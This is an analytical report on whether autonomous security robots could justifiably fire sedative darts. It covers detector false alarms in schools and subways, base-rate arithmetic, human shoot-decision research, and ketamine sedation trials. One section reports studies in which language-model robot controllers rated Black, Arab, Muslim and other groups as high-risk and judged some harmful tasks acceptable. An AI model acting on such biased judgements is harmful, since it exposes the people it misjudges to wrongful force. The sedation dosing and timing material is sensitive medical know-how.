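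Detectors mistake ordinary objects for guns partly because a gun takes up so little of a surveillance image. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) lists poor video quality, changing light and similar-looking objects as further reasons for errors. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) shows a detector mistaking a student's book for a gun, then correcting the error once it also used the position of the student's body. This approach is promising, but it could still make mistakes because people also hold phones and snacks as they would hold a gun.

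Play-fighting is even harder to recognise. In a short clip, two friends wrestling can look almost identical to one man strangling another, because the difference is consent. Software could wait to see whether they laugh or let go, but if the attack is real, waiting gives the attacker more time to hurt the victim. A classifier with only two labels, "normal" and "violence", will handle play-fights well only if its developers include many of them among the normal examples.

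A detector would correctly identify a plain-clothes police officer's drawn pistol but mistake the officer for an attacker. At Lakewood Church, where two off-duty officers shot the attacker, a robot would have had to distinguish between at least three armed people. A city could give its officers radio tags that tell the robot not to fire at them. But an officer from another city wouldn't have one, and someone could steal a tag.

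The hardest case on the station concourse is a bystander who has taken the knife from the attacker and is standing over him. A violence classifier gives the scene a high score without indicating who started the fight, and an object detector finds the knife in the bystander's hand. Software that tracked each person from the start could record who struck first, but the robot may arrive after the first blow, people in a crowd block the camera, and the software can swap two people's identities while they grapple.

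None of the accuracy figures above measures this choice, and Borodin and colleagues left identity tracking out of their study. A buyer could ask for a direct test in which actors stage attacks, a defender takes the weapon, and testers count how often the software still identifies the attacker.

### Errors in schools and subway stations

The best-documented false alarm happened in Baltimore County, Maryland, on October 20, 2025. Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School, was sitting outside with friends after football practice and had been eating Doritos. Omnilert, a system that searches the school district's camera footage for guns, raised an alert. Police arrived, pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. He told The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, that they found only the crisp packet.

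Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) shows that the software was only part of the problem. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff reviewed and cancelled it within two minutes. At 7:17 the principal, who didn't know it had been cancelled, reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23. Fifteen people had received the alert. The state's inspector general for education found that zooming in on the image on a phone could make a user overlook the text message cancelling the alert.

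Accounts differ on what triggered the software. A company spokesperson told The Banner that lighting and other problems with the image made the packet look like a gun. The inspector general concluded that the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip or pocket, triggered it. If so, body position may have helped cause this error, although it corrected the one with the book.

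School officials said that Omnilert had worked as intended. A tool that flags doubtful objects for a person to check will flag some harmless ones. A robot that fired on the first alert would have hit Allen before anyone could cancel the alert. Allen later went into therapy. In November 2026, four students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). They allege that officers forced them to their knees and handcuffed them.

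The district's overall record is more informative than this one case. Staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. With more than 7,000 cameras, even 9,000 alerts would be less than one per camera per year, so the software rarely makes a mistake on any given image. But real guns in schools are so rare that nearly all of its alerts didn't need police. The software may also produce more alarms than schools receive, since Matthews reports that Omnilert's staff review alerts before passing them on.

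Weapon detectors raise false alarms, and human reviewers don't catch all of them. A middle school in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after a ZeroEyes system flagged a student's clarinet as a gun. The company's analysts are supposed to confirm each alert, but they evidently failed to stop this one. Jacobs notes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that ZeroEyes has released little public data about its accuracy. A Pennsylvania high school agreed to help train a detector that uses Wi-Fi signals instead of cameras, but switched it off after it kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026).

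Missed weapons make the news less often than false alarms, but the consequences can be much worse. At Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, a 17-year-old fired ten shots in 17 seconds, killing one student and wounding another before killing himself. The school's Omnilert gun-detection system was running but didn't detect the pistol, because he never showed it to a camera connected to the system. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) found little to no empirical evidence that such systems have prevented shootings. Carder's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (2026) reports that one district's system identified six real firearms. That is a benefit, but it is hard to weigh without the number of false alarms and missed guns.

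#### Evolv's scanners

Evolv Technologies makes walk-through scanners for schools, stadiums and hospitals. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of falsely claiming that its AI would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. According to the complaint, the scanners missed a seven-inch knife that someone brought into a school in October 2022 and used to stab a student. School officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate rose to 50%. The proposed settlement would ban Evolv from making unsupported claims about its products and let certain schools cancel their contracts.

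That episode shows why a buyer should never accept a detection rate without the false-alarm rate at the same setting, since a seller can make either number look excellent by ignoring the other.

New York also tried the scanners in its subway, where they performed 2,749 scans. The EFF, a digital rights group, reports that they found 12 knives and no guns, and gave 118 false alarms. That is a false alarm in 4.3% of scans, or about ten for each knife found. A robot watching a whole concourse would have a harder task than a scanner checking one person at a time, and it would be looking for attacks, which are far rarer than people carrying knives.

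### Whether errors fall equally on different groups

Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes that racial bias played a part. The inspector general concluded that Omnilert "did not show any bias", on the grounds that the software considers objects and movement but not race or gender. This does not rule out bias, because software that never receives a person's race can still make more errors about one group, for example if a dark object is harder to distinguish against dark skin in poor light. Finding out whether Omnilert does so would require comparing its error rates across groups, and the reasoning reported from the investigation does not include that comparison.

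A proper test would compare false alarms per thousand students, by race, across many schools. The district has thousands of past alerts, which might be enough. The comparison would have to account for where the cameras are, because a group that passes more cameras will trigger more false alarms even if the software is equally accurate for every group.

People can add bias after the software has finished. Davis asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if Allen and his teammates had been white. We can't tell from one incident, but the district could check whether staff pass on alerts about Black students more often than alerts about other students when the images are equally ambiguous. If a robot applies force by itself, people in groups for which its software makes more errors are more likely to be hurt.

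### How rare attacks produce false alarms

The following example is illustrative. A station has 100,000 visits a day and one serious attack in ten years, so the *base rate* is one attack in 365 million visits. Suppose that the software raises one false alarm per million visits and detects 90% of attacks. The chance that any given alarm is real is

$$\frac{d \times b}{d \times b + f \times (1-b)}$$

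where *d* is the share of attacks detected, *b* is the base rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. This comes to about 0.25%. Over ten years there would be 365 false alarms and one real attack, which the software might miss.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms at the station | False alarms per real attack | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 visits | 100 a day | 365,000 | 1 in 400,000 |
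| 1 in 100,000 visits | 1 a day | 3,650 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 1 in 1 million visits | 1 every ten days | 365 | 1 in 400 |
| 1 in 365 million visits | 1 every ten years | 1 | About 1 in 2 |

At the rate from the subway trial, the station would have about 4,300 false alarms a day, so one in a million is an optimistic assumption. It is even more optimistic when measured per clip. If 100 cameras ran around the clock and their footage was split into five-second clips, the software would process about 1.7 million clips a day. One false alarm every ten days would then mean one in 17 million clips, whereas the best model in the study by Borodin and colleagues made two errors in 112.

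Catching more attacks would hardly make alarms more reliable. If the software caught every attack instead of 90%, the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 0.25% to 0.27%. Requiring two detectors to agree could help a great deal. If each had a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 and their errors were independent, the combined rate would be one in a million. Their errors probably wouldn't be independent, though, because a noisy play-fight could fool both the video classifier and the sound detector.

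The result also depends on what counts as an attack. If the station had one fist fight a week and the robot was meant to respond to those too, a false alarm rate of one in a million visits would produce only 0.7 false alarms per real event, and more than half of the alarms would be real. But sedating someone over a fist fight is much harder to justify.

#### Switching the robot on after a human alarm

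The ratio of false alarms to real attacks is much lower if the software runs only after a person has raised the alarm. Suppose that station staff press a button 100 times in ten years, once for a serious attack, and that about 2,000 people pass through the robot's view each time before staff switch the software off again. The software then analyses 200,000 visits instead of 365 million. At one false alarm per million visits, it would produce 0.2 false alarms per real attack instead of 365.

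The error rate would be higher in these minutes, because people run, scream and grab each other once an alarm sounds. If it rose a hundredfold, to one in 10,000, there would be 20 false alarms per real attack, still 18 times fewer than with the robot always on. The rate would have to rise about 1,800-fold to cancel the benefit, so the case for a human alarm doesn't depend much on the exact assumptions.

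Relying on somebody to press a button adds a delay of as much as 90 seconds in the slow case of the time budget, and the robot may not have detected the first blow by then. Fixed cameras could keep the last minute or two of video so that the software could search it for the person who started the attack, but they would have to record everyone all the time.

A human alarm also doesn't prevent the software from mistaking the bystander with the knife for the attacker. If the software picked the wrong person in one in ten attacks where someone fought back, a more reliable alarm wouldn't lower that error rate.

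## Deciding whether force is justified

Whether force is justified depends on what the attacker is about to do and what else could stop him. A robot may correctly identify a man holding a knife as the person who stabbed someone, but that isn't enough to decide whether to fire. He may be raising the knife again, backing away or about to drop it.

### What the robot would have to judge

At least six questions remain after a correct detection. Sensors can help with all of them, but to very different degrees.

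| Question | What sensors can measure | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Is harm imminent? | Distance to the nearest person, speed, position of the blade | Whether he will strike again |
| Does he intend harm? | Earlier blows, if a camera caught them | Whether he is attacking, defending or confused |
| Would something milder do? | Open exits, officers nearby | Whether he would respond to talk or a siren |
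| Is there time for a warning? | Seconds until he could reach someone | Whether he would understand and obey |
| Who else might be hit? | Range, people near the line of fire | How much risk to them is acceptable |
| Has he surrendered? | Empty hands, raised arms, spoken words | Whether he means it |

The fifth question is mostly geometry, and a robot could probably answer it better than a frightened officer. Judging whether someone has surrendered is much harder. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) describes an American case in which a man named Rowe kicked someone, who then attacked him with a knife. Because Rowe had stepped back after the kick, he regained his right to defend himself. Software can easily track a step backwards, but people also step back to make room for a swing, and telling that apart from a retreat takes experience of how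 people behave in fights.

In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) present a system that matches photographs of seized knives to a catalogue of 543 types. UK police forces already use it. They also tested four AI systems on 27 public recordings from British officers' body cameras, 118 minutes in total. The best system had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 63.1 out of 100 for detecting events such as restraint or Taser use. Events that the recordings didn't support made up 13.6% of its output, and it attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker.

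The last figure matters for surrender because the right response to "drop it" or "I've dropped it" depends on who is speaking. The recordings over-represent severe and high-profile incidents, and Mustafa and Husain call them a pilot stress test, so ordinary footage might be easier. But the software they tested helps people review footage afterwards, when a person has time to correct its mistakes.

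### How well people decide in under a second

A fair assessment compares a robot with people, who also make mistakes when deciding whether to use force. In February 1999, New York police officers searching for a rape suspect shot and killed Amadou Diallo, an unarmed Black man, because they thought he had a weapon. According to Police Chief Magazine's *Racial Bias in the Decision to Shoot?*, his death helped prompt experiments on how people decide whether to shoot.

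In *Across the Thin Blue Line* (2007), Correll, Park and colleagues used a simple video game. A man appears in a street or park, holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a wallet, a phone or a Coke can. The player presses "shoot" or "don't shoot" as fast as possible. Half of the men are armed and half are Black. The first study had 124 Denver police officers, 113 officers from 14 states and 127 Denver civilians. Each player made 100 decisions and had 850 milliseconds for each one. Players chose wrongly in 4.7% of trials and ran out of time in another 4.8%.

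A second study, with 31 officers and 45 civilians, cut the time limit to 630 milliseconds. Errors rose to 16% and timeouts to 17%. The paper doesn't list separate error rates for officers and civilians, but for trials that players answered in time, these rates can be roughly estimated from the published averages.

| Share of unarmed men shot (reconstructed) | 850 milliseconds | 630 milliseconds |
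|---|---|---|
| Police officers | About 4% | About 15% |
| Civilians | About 6% | About 32% |

Officers who had an extra 220 milliseconds therefore fired about a quarter as many wrong shots, although the comparison is between different and fairly small groups. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* (Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson, 2017) uses a model that explains why time helps. In this model, the brain gradually takes in noisy evidence, and a person acts when the running total reaches one of two thresholds, "shoot" or "don't shoot". Under time pressure people move the thresholds closer together, which makes them faster but lets a few misleading pieces of evidence decide the outcome. A robot's designer faces the same trade-off when choosing how many video frames the software should examine before it acts.

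The game is most useful for comparing conditions, such as having more or less time to decide. Its error rates aren't the rates at which officers shoot unarmed people in the street, because the players couldn't shout a warning, take cover or wait, and nobody was going to shoot back.

*Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of 15 eye-tracking studies, links accurate decisions to precise visual attention. In one of the studies, elite officers who correctly shot an armed suspect increased their fixation on the object in his hand from 18% to 71%. A robot has an advantage here because its software can check every visible hand at once, unless the crowd blocks its view.

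#### The dispute over racial bias

In the first Denver study, all three groups took longer to decide not to shoot unarmed Black men than unarmed white men. The officers from across the country took 648 milliseconds on average for Black men and 635 for white men. Civilians also needed less evidence to shoot a Black man than a white man, while officers showed little or no such difference. Correll and colleagues suggest that training helps officers override the stereotype, even though the stereotype still slows them down.

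Later experiments agree only partly. *The World Is Not Black and White*, by Sadler, Correll and colleagues, again found anti-Black bias in the response times of students and police officers. *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* tested police and civilians with Arab and white targets. Participants responded faster and more accurately when an armed man was Arab than when he was white, though the effects were small. In *Pulling away from the trigger*, participants were more likely to shoot armed Black men than armed white men, but race made no difference for unarmed men, the group that matters most for wrongful force.

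Different time limits may explain some of the disagreement. Pleskac and colleagues note that bias tends to show up in errors when players have 630 milliseconds to respond and in response times when they have 850. If so, a little more time could prevent some biased shootings without removing the bias.

Field data are even harder to interpret. Correll and colleagues cite US Justice Department figures from 2001 in which police killed Black suspects at about five times the rate of white suspects, per head of population. Critics object that a comparison per head ignores how often officers meet people of each group in dangerous situations. Comparing only people whom officers shot avoids this problem. In police records from 2010 to 2017, Black people who were shot were more likely to survive than others who were shot, which could mean that officers shot them on weaker grounds. This evidence is indirect,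 and none of these figures is a rate of mistaken shootings.

Joseph Cesario, one of the researchers behind the evidence model, disagrees. He argued on the podcast Manifold that there is no widespread racial bias in police shootings, and that the criminal context officers face drives their decisions to shoot. But he accepts that there is evidence of bias in lesser force, such as the use of Tasers. That evidence is more relevant to a robot with a dart launcher than the dispute about guns, because the robot would use lesser force.

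A fair robot could be an improvement on human officers. *Disrupting the Effects of Implicit Bias* reports that training officers about their biases has had, at best, no effect on racial disparities in the field, and recommends reducing the actions that leave officers the most discretion. A robot with fixed rules would have less discretion when deciding whether to fire. However, somebody has to choose the rules and the training footage, and a biased choice would affect every robot that runs the software.

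### Whether a robot would show more restraint

The best argument for letting a machine decide is that it has no life to protect. An officer who waits to see whether a man is pulling out a phone or a gun may die if it's a gun. A robot can wait, because if the man shoots it, the city loses only money. A robot sent towards Diallo could have approached him and looked at what was in his hand. The argument also fits the law, because a robot is property and has no right of self-preservation, as Zhu and colleagues point out.

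Robots also have no fear or fatigue. According to a PoliceOne article for police officers, training has removed racial bias in the laboratory, but stress from threat or danger reverses the gains. In *Cardiac afferent activity modulates the expression of racial stereotypes*, 30 people played the shooting game with pictures timed to different phases of their heartbeat, and the phase affected how racially biased their errors were. The study is small and its *p*-value is 0.027, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it, but a robot certainly has no heartbeat that could affect its decisions.

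The argument for restraint is convincing when the officer is the only person in danger. It is much weaker on a station concourse, where the robot would fire to protect another passenger. If the robot waits two seconds to be sure, that passenger bears the risk and could be seriously hurt. A robot could still show some restraint by driving between the attacker and the victim, if it is fast enough.

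A robot's lack of fear doesn't by itself make it restrained. Some officers hold back because they dread killing an innocent person, but a robot has no such dread and fires whenever the threshold in its settings is met. After a bad attack, frightened city officials could lower that threshold on all of the city's robots overnight.

Sceptics also reply that robots lack context. Missy Cummings, who warned that AI can perform miserably outside its training data, says in 404 Media's article that it can't handle the ambiguous situations that guards and police face daily. Sheila Sparks, whose family runs a guard company in Ohio, says that calming people down takes a human touch. She has a commercial interest in human guards, but her point is plausible. At a railway station, for example, an officer may recognise a man with a knife as a confused regular who responds to his first name, or learn from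 a passer-by that he works in the station's kitchen.

The robot can also provoke the behaviour it has to judge. Zhu and colleagues argue that a person who reasonably feels threatened by a robot may be justified in hitting it. If a frightened passenger swings a suitcase at the robot, its software must not count that as an attack on a person. A robot allowed to defend itself would lose its main advantage over an officer, which is that it doesn't need to use force to protect itself.

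### How AI models judge physical danger

Vision-language models might supply some of the missing context because their training is so broad. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the leading models of September 2025 understand physical safety. Its benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, is based on injury reports from American hospitals. It includes 319 written scenarios and 287 AI-generated videos of 5 to 10 seconds in which a safe situation becomes dangerous. Human raters supplied the correct answers, and the researchers dropped cases on which the raters disagreed too much.

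GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 did well on text, identifying the most likely injury from four options in 92.3% of the scenarios on average. They did worse on two questions about actions, both of which a robot has to answer when deciding whether to fire a dart. The best score was 74% for predicting whether an action would reduce the risk, increase it or make no difference, and 66% for predicting how serious the likely injury would be afterwards.

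The models recognised risks less accurately in video than in text. Accuracy was 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5, but fell much less for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jindal and colleagues also asked the models for the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos. In a stabbing, a robot that is off by half a second can act too late to prevent another wound, or dart someone who was about to stop.

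The small, fast models that fit on a robot generally scored lower than large ones. Giving a model more time to reason improved its answers, so a robot's designer again has to trade speed for accuracy.

Newer models would probably score higher. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) reported about 90% agreement on injury questions for older models on an earlier version of the benchmark, so text questions of this kind were already fairly easy. But both benchmarks mainly cover accidents, such as a child swallowing a pill, where nobody disputes who needs help. They contain little that resembles a fight, in which protecting one person means hurting another, so high scores on them are necessary but far from sufficient for a robot that uses force.

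#### Discrimination by robot controllers

*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) reports the most directly relevant test of discrimination, though the test is old. It gave two language models a sentence in which a security patrol officer rates a person's risk as low, medium or high, and changed only the description of the person. Mistral 7B gave "high" a probability of at least 0.5 for people described as Black, Arab, Muslim, Jewish or deaf, among others, and rated Japanese, British and European people as the least risky. GPT-3.5 gave "high" a probability near zero for almost everyone, but about 0.5 for Iraqis.

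Azeem and colleagues also asked the December 2023 versions of four chatbots about 31 harmful tasks for a robot. Microsoft's Copilot rated one task acceptable, the fewest of the four, and HuggingChat rated ten, the most. Three of the four rated it feasible to sort people entering a secure building into separate lines for permitted visitors and criminals, although nobody can tell from a person's appearance whether they are a criminal.

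These models are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The newer *VIGNETTE* (2025) suggests that at least one part of the problem has persisted. It compared the choices of the model Llama 3.2 with and without pictures of the people concerned. With pictures, the model was more likely to select British and other European people, and less likely to select Chinese, Vietnamese and Pakistani people. The choices did not involve force, but the result shows that a text-only test can miss bias that appears when a model is given pictures of people.

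A buyer could test directly whether a person's race, age or build affects how often the software recommends force. Actors who differ in these traits would perform the same ambiguous scenes in the same clothes, and testers would compare the results. A few hundred scenes would be enough to detect a large difference but not a small one.

### How certain the robot should be

No system will ever be completely certain, so somebody has to decide how sure the robot must be before it fires. A simple calculation gives a starting point. Let *p* be the probability that the person is a real attacker, *B* the harm that force would prevent if he is, and *H* the harm of striking him if he is innocent. If the robot fires, the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*H*. If it holds fire, the expected harm is *pB*. Firing gives the lower expected harm when

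$$(1-p)H < pB, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

If *H* is 1 and *B* is 9, meaning that stopping an attacker prevents nine times as much harm as a wrongful dart causes, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. The robot should then fire at anyone who is more than 10% likely to be an attacker. The points in Correll's video game imply a threshold of one third, because shooting an unarmed man left a player 25 points worse off than sparing him, and failing to shoot an armed man left the player 50 points worse off than shooting him.

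*B* must include only the harm that force would actually prevent. If the robot arrives when two thirds of the harm has already happened, *B* falls from 9 to 3 and the threshold rises to 0.25. If the weapon works only after the attack is over, *B* is close to zero and firing is almost never justified. Risk to bystanders also raises the threshold. If every shot causes an expected harm of 0.5 to other people, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.15.

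The probability *p* must also account for how rare attacks are, so a detector's confidence score can't be used in its place. In the earlier station example, where *p* is 0.25%, firing on an alarm alone would make sense only if *B* were at least about 400 times *H*.

#### The value of waiting

The calculation so far compares firing with doing nothing, but the robot can often wait and look again. Suppose two more seconds of video would show for certain whether the man is an attacker, and a real attacker would do 0.5 units of harm in that time. The expected harm of waiting is then 0.5*p*, and the expected harm of firing immediately is still (1 − *p*) × 1. Firing immediately is better only when *p* is above 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67.

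The option to wait therefore raises the threshold from 0.1 to 0.67, which supports restraint, but the case for waiting depends on the scene. If the man has his knife at somebody's throat, a two-second delay might cause 5 units of harm instead of 0.5, and the threshold drops to 0.17. Two more seconds also won't bring certainty if a crowd is blocking the camera. A robot that applied one fixed threshold to every scene would wait too long in some cases and fire too early in others.

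#### The objection from rights

Many people would reject a threshold of 0.1, however careful the calculation behind it. If a robot fired darts at ten people who were each 10% likely to be attackers, about nine of them would be innocent. Under the formula, this is justified because stopping the one real attack outweighs the harm of nine wrongful darts. But the nine didn't consent to being used this way, and people who reject the threshold would say that a benefit to someone else can't override a person's right not to be attacked.

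Defenders of the 0.1 threshold can reply that we already accept some risk of this kind. Self-defence law requires only a reasonable belief, so a person who reasonably mistakes a phone for a gun may be justified in using force. That is a fair point about mistakes in general, but it doesn't justify a threshold of 0.1, because few people would call a belief reasonable if it had a nine in ten chance of being wrong.

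Another reply is that every passenger gains from a safer station, so all of them might agree to the risk in advance. This reply works best if everyone faces the same risk. If the software makes more mistakes about young Black men, they bear more of the risk for a benefit that everyone shares, and they would have good reason to refuse. The formula doesn't account for this, because it includes only the total harm and not who suffers it.

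A council that takes the objection seriously could set a minimum level of certainty, say 95%, and use the formula only to raise it. That would protect innocent people from the robot much better, but it would expose the attacker's next victims to more harm. In the example, when the robot is 90% sure and can't usefully wait, the expected harm is 8.1 units if it holds fire and 0.1 if it fires.

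## Stopping an attacker with a sedative

No sedative available today is both quick enough to end an attack and safe enough to give to a stranger. The fastest injected sedatives still take minutes to work, and they are also the ones that most often leave people needing help to breathe. A drug that met both requirements would let a robot put an attacker to sleep with a dart, so that nobody had to shoot him with a gun and he woke up under guard.

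### Why one dart can't suit everyone

A drug injected into a muscle has to enter the blood, reach the brain and build up there before the person feels much. *A Comparative Analysis Between Ketamine Versus Combination of Midazolam and Haloperidol* (Zaki, Shaban and colleagues, 2022) puts this at four to five minutes for ketamine, an anaesthetic and one of the fastest options. Injecting it into a vein cuts the time to one or two minutes, but that requires a trained person and a patient who holds still, so a dart would have to inject the drug into muscle.

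Choosing the dose is even harder than making the drug work quickly. Doctors usually set it by body weight, so a 100-kilogram man needs about twice as much as a 50-kilogram woman. A robot's cameras might estimate weight as well as a paramedic does, but they can't detect a weak heart, or the alcohol and opioids that add to a sedative's effect on breathing. *The meaning of Moscow* (Fidler, 2005) quotes the British government's view that police who use any such drug need to know the person's medical history, including what else he has taken, but a robot wouldn't have this information about a stranger in a crowd.

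A sedative's *safety margin* is the gap between the dose that sedates a person and the dose that stops their breathing. If the margin were wide, a robot could safely give everyone a large dose. With a narrow margin, any fixed dose will leave some people awake and put others in danger. A larger dose works faster, but it is closer to the dose that stops breathing.

Paramedics can misjudge a sedative even when they can see and touch the patient. In 2017, a paramedic in Arizona injected David Cutler, who weighed 60 kilograms, with more ketamine than guidelines recommend for that weight. Cutler stopped breathing and died. Foley, Johnson and Lum (2024) report in *Dozens of Deaths Reveal Risks of Injecting Sedatives Into People Restrained* that the paramedic was surprised because his training had taught him that ketamine didn't affect breathing. Officials ruled that heat and LSD caused the death,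 while experts hired by Cutler's family blamed heat stroke and the ketamine.

### How long sedation takes in patients

The best evidence on speed comes from a Canadian trial that Zaki and colleagues summarise. Between 2018 and 2020, staff in hospital emergency departments gave 39 agitated patients ketamine and 40 others a combination of midazolam, a sedative, and haloperidol, an antipsychotic. Patients were assigned at random, and the trial was blinded so that expectations would not affect the results. The median *time to sedation*, from the injection until the patient was calm enough to control, was 5.8 minutes with ketamine and 14.7 minutes with the combination.

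The trial included 79 patients, although its protocol, *Rapid agitation control with ketamine in the emergency department (RACKED)*, planned for about 184. That was enough to show that ketamine is faster, but too few to measure its dangers. Two of the 39 ketamine patients stopped breathing, as did one of the 40 others. The ketamine figure is about 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 17%.

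Ambulance crews work in conditions closer to a robot's. *Chemical sedation of excited delirium in the pre-hospital setting* (Armour, 2020) reviews nine studies of sedation by these crews. The table shows three of these studies alongside the two hospital trials. The Hennepin studies took place in and around Minneapolis.

| Study | Drug | Time to sedation (minutes) | Harm reported |
|---|---|---|---|
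| Canadian hospital trial, 79 patients, randomised | Ketamine | 5.8 | 2 of 39 stopped breathing |
| | Midazolam and haloperidol | 14.7 | 1 of 40 stopped breathing |
| US hospital trial, 86 patients, randomised | Ketamine | 15 | More high blood pressure and fast heartbeat |
| | Haloperidol and lorazepam | 36 | One death after cardiac arrest |
| Hennepin ambulance study, 146 patients, not randomised | Ketamine | 5 | Nearly 40% needed a breathing tube |
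| | Haloperidol | 17 | About 4% needed a breathing tube |
| Hennepin, physically violent patients, no comparison group | Ketamine | 4.2 | 57% needed a breathing tube |
| Ambulance records of 52 patients, no comparison group | Ketamine | 2 (mean) | 3 serious breathing problems |

The two-minute figure in the last row is the most encouraging for a sedative dart, but the evidence for it is the weakest because the records were incomplete and nobody measured sedation objectively. A dart might also work much more slowly, since sedation took 15 minutes in the US trial, almost three times as long as with the same drug in Canada.

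Even the fastest drug doesn't work on everyone. In the main Hennepin study, crews adequately sedated 95% of the patients given ketamine and 65% of those given haloperidol. In another series of ambulance patients, 40% of those given ketamine needed further sedation.

The 40% rate of *intubation*, in which staff put a tube into the windpipe so that a machine can breathe for the patient, probably overstates how many people would have suffocated without a tube. Armour points out that doctors may sometimes have intubated because they were uneasy about ketamine, not because the patient needed it. In one of the studies, a single practitioner performed 55% of the intubations. But the patients in all of these studies had trained people beside them who could recognise trouble and help, whereas a person sedated by a robot would have to wait for somebody to arrive.

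The robot would also sedate people who had attacked nobody. In the earlier station example with a human alarm, there were about 20 false alarms for each real attack. If the robot fired at all 20 people, about one would stop breathing at the Canadian rate, and about eight would need a breathing tube at the Hennepin rate. Calm, healthy passengers might do better than agitated patients, though frail or drunk ones might do worse.

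### What happens before the drug works

In the virtual-reality school shooting, men who faced no robot hit a victim about every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, an attacker would hit about 41 more people after being struck by a ketamine dart if the drug took 5.8 minutes to sedate him, as it did for the median patient in the Canadian trial. With the drug combination, which took 14.7 minutes, he would hit about 104. Under the optimistic estimate of two minutes, he would hit about 14. A man with a knife would probably be slower, but at one victim a minute he could still stab five more people in 5.8 minutes.

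These figures may overstate the harm, because a sedative can make someone clumsy before it makes him calm. The Canadian researchers rated patients on a ten-level scale from "combative" to "unarousable", and did not try to determine when a patient could no longer hurt anyone. If that happened halfway through, after 2.9 minutes, the simulated attacker would still have hit about 20 more people.

The time budget allowed three minutes for a sedative to work, which now looks optimistic. If we use the Canadian median instead, a fast drone would take 368 seconds to end an attack and the slow ground robot would take 482, while the average school attack in 2024 lasted 198 seconds. Under the earlier formula, firing such a slow weapon would almost never be justified.

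A sedative also can't be withdrawn once a dart has injected it, whether an officer or a robot fired the dart. If an attacker drops his knife ten seconds after being hit, he will still lose consciousness minutes later, when force is no longer needed. By contrast, an officer who is hitting someone or aiming a gun at him can stop when he surrenders.

The delay could also easily lead a robot to fire again, because a man still standing after a minute might be classified as missed when the drug was only starting to work. In Colorado in 2020, a paramedic gave Hunter Barr two injections of ketamine a few minutes apart while officers held him face down. Barr died within hours, and the coroner attributed the death to the ketamine. His father, who had called for help, said that Barr was already subdued and that he could not see why anyone had given the second injection.

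### The Hennepin studies

The Hennepin figures come from research that has become notorious for its methods. *The Hennepin Healthcare Forced Ketamine Studies, Excited Delirium, and Police Violence* (Elliott and Wilson, 2025) explains that ambulances of Hennepin Healthcare, a Minneapolis hospital system, carried only ketamine for six months of the year and only haloperidol for the other six. Paramedics gave patients whichever drug the ambulance carried, even when they had a medical reason to prefer the other one, and timed each patient with a stopwatch.

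None of the 146 people had agreed to take part. The researchers told them afterwards and let them withdraw their data. The hospital's ethics board had waived consent, judging that the study posed no more than "minimal risk", meaning the kind of risk people meet in daily life or a routine examination. That judgement is very hard to reconcile with nearly 40% of one group ending up on a breathing tube. A second study, of ketamine against midazolam, began in 2017 on the same terms. Hennepin suspended it in June 2018, after the *Minneapolis Star Tribune* reported on the research.

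The newspaper also reported that, according to a leaked review by the city's police oversight office, officers had urged paramedics to sedate people, sometimes when there seemed to be no need. Those injected included a suspected jaywalker and a woman who asked for asthma medicine after police sprayed her with Mace. Paramedics handcuffed the woman to a stretcher and gave her ketamine, and she stopped breathing. Of the people injected, 40% were Black and 10% were American Indian, in a county where those groups make up 14.5% and 1.1% of the population.

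Hennepin's doctors defended the research. The hospital system paid for three investigations, and all three cleared it, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found serious violations and sent warning letters to two investigators. One patient, Brittany Buckley, sued and lost. Elliott and Wilson also report that two of the researchers were licensed police officers and that the hospital system received more than $1.1 million from Axon, the maker of the Taser, between 2005 and 2018. A council that receives a safety study from a seller should ask who paid for it.

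The consent problem would also make a sedative robot hard to test. American rules allow emergency research without consent only when the patient's life is in danger and the treatment might benefit him directly, but a robot's dart is meant to protect the people around the attacker. Researchers could measure how quickly the drug works in healthy volunteers who consent, but those volunteers wouldn't have been drinking, running or fighting, as an attacker may have been.

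#### Excited delirium

Hennepin's defenders said that ketamine was the best treatment for *excited delirium*, a supposed medical condition marked by extreme agitation, "superhuman strength" and little sensitivity to pain. They said the condition often killed people who went untreated. Charles Wetli, a Miami pathologist, coined the term in the 1980s to explain why some cocaine users had died suddenly, many of them after police restrained them. He also used it to explain the deaths of more than a dozen Black women, which investigators later attributed to a serial killer.

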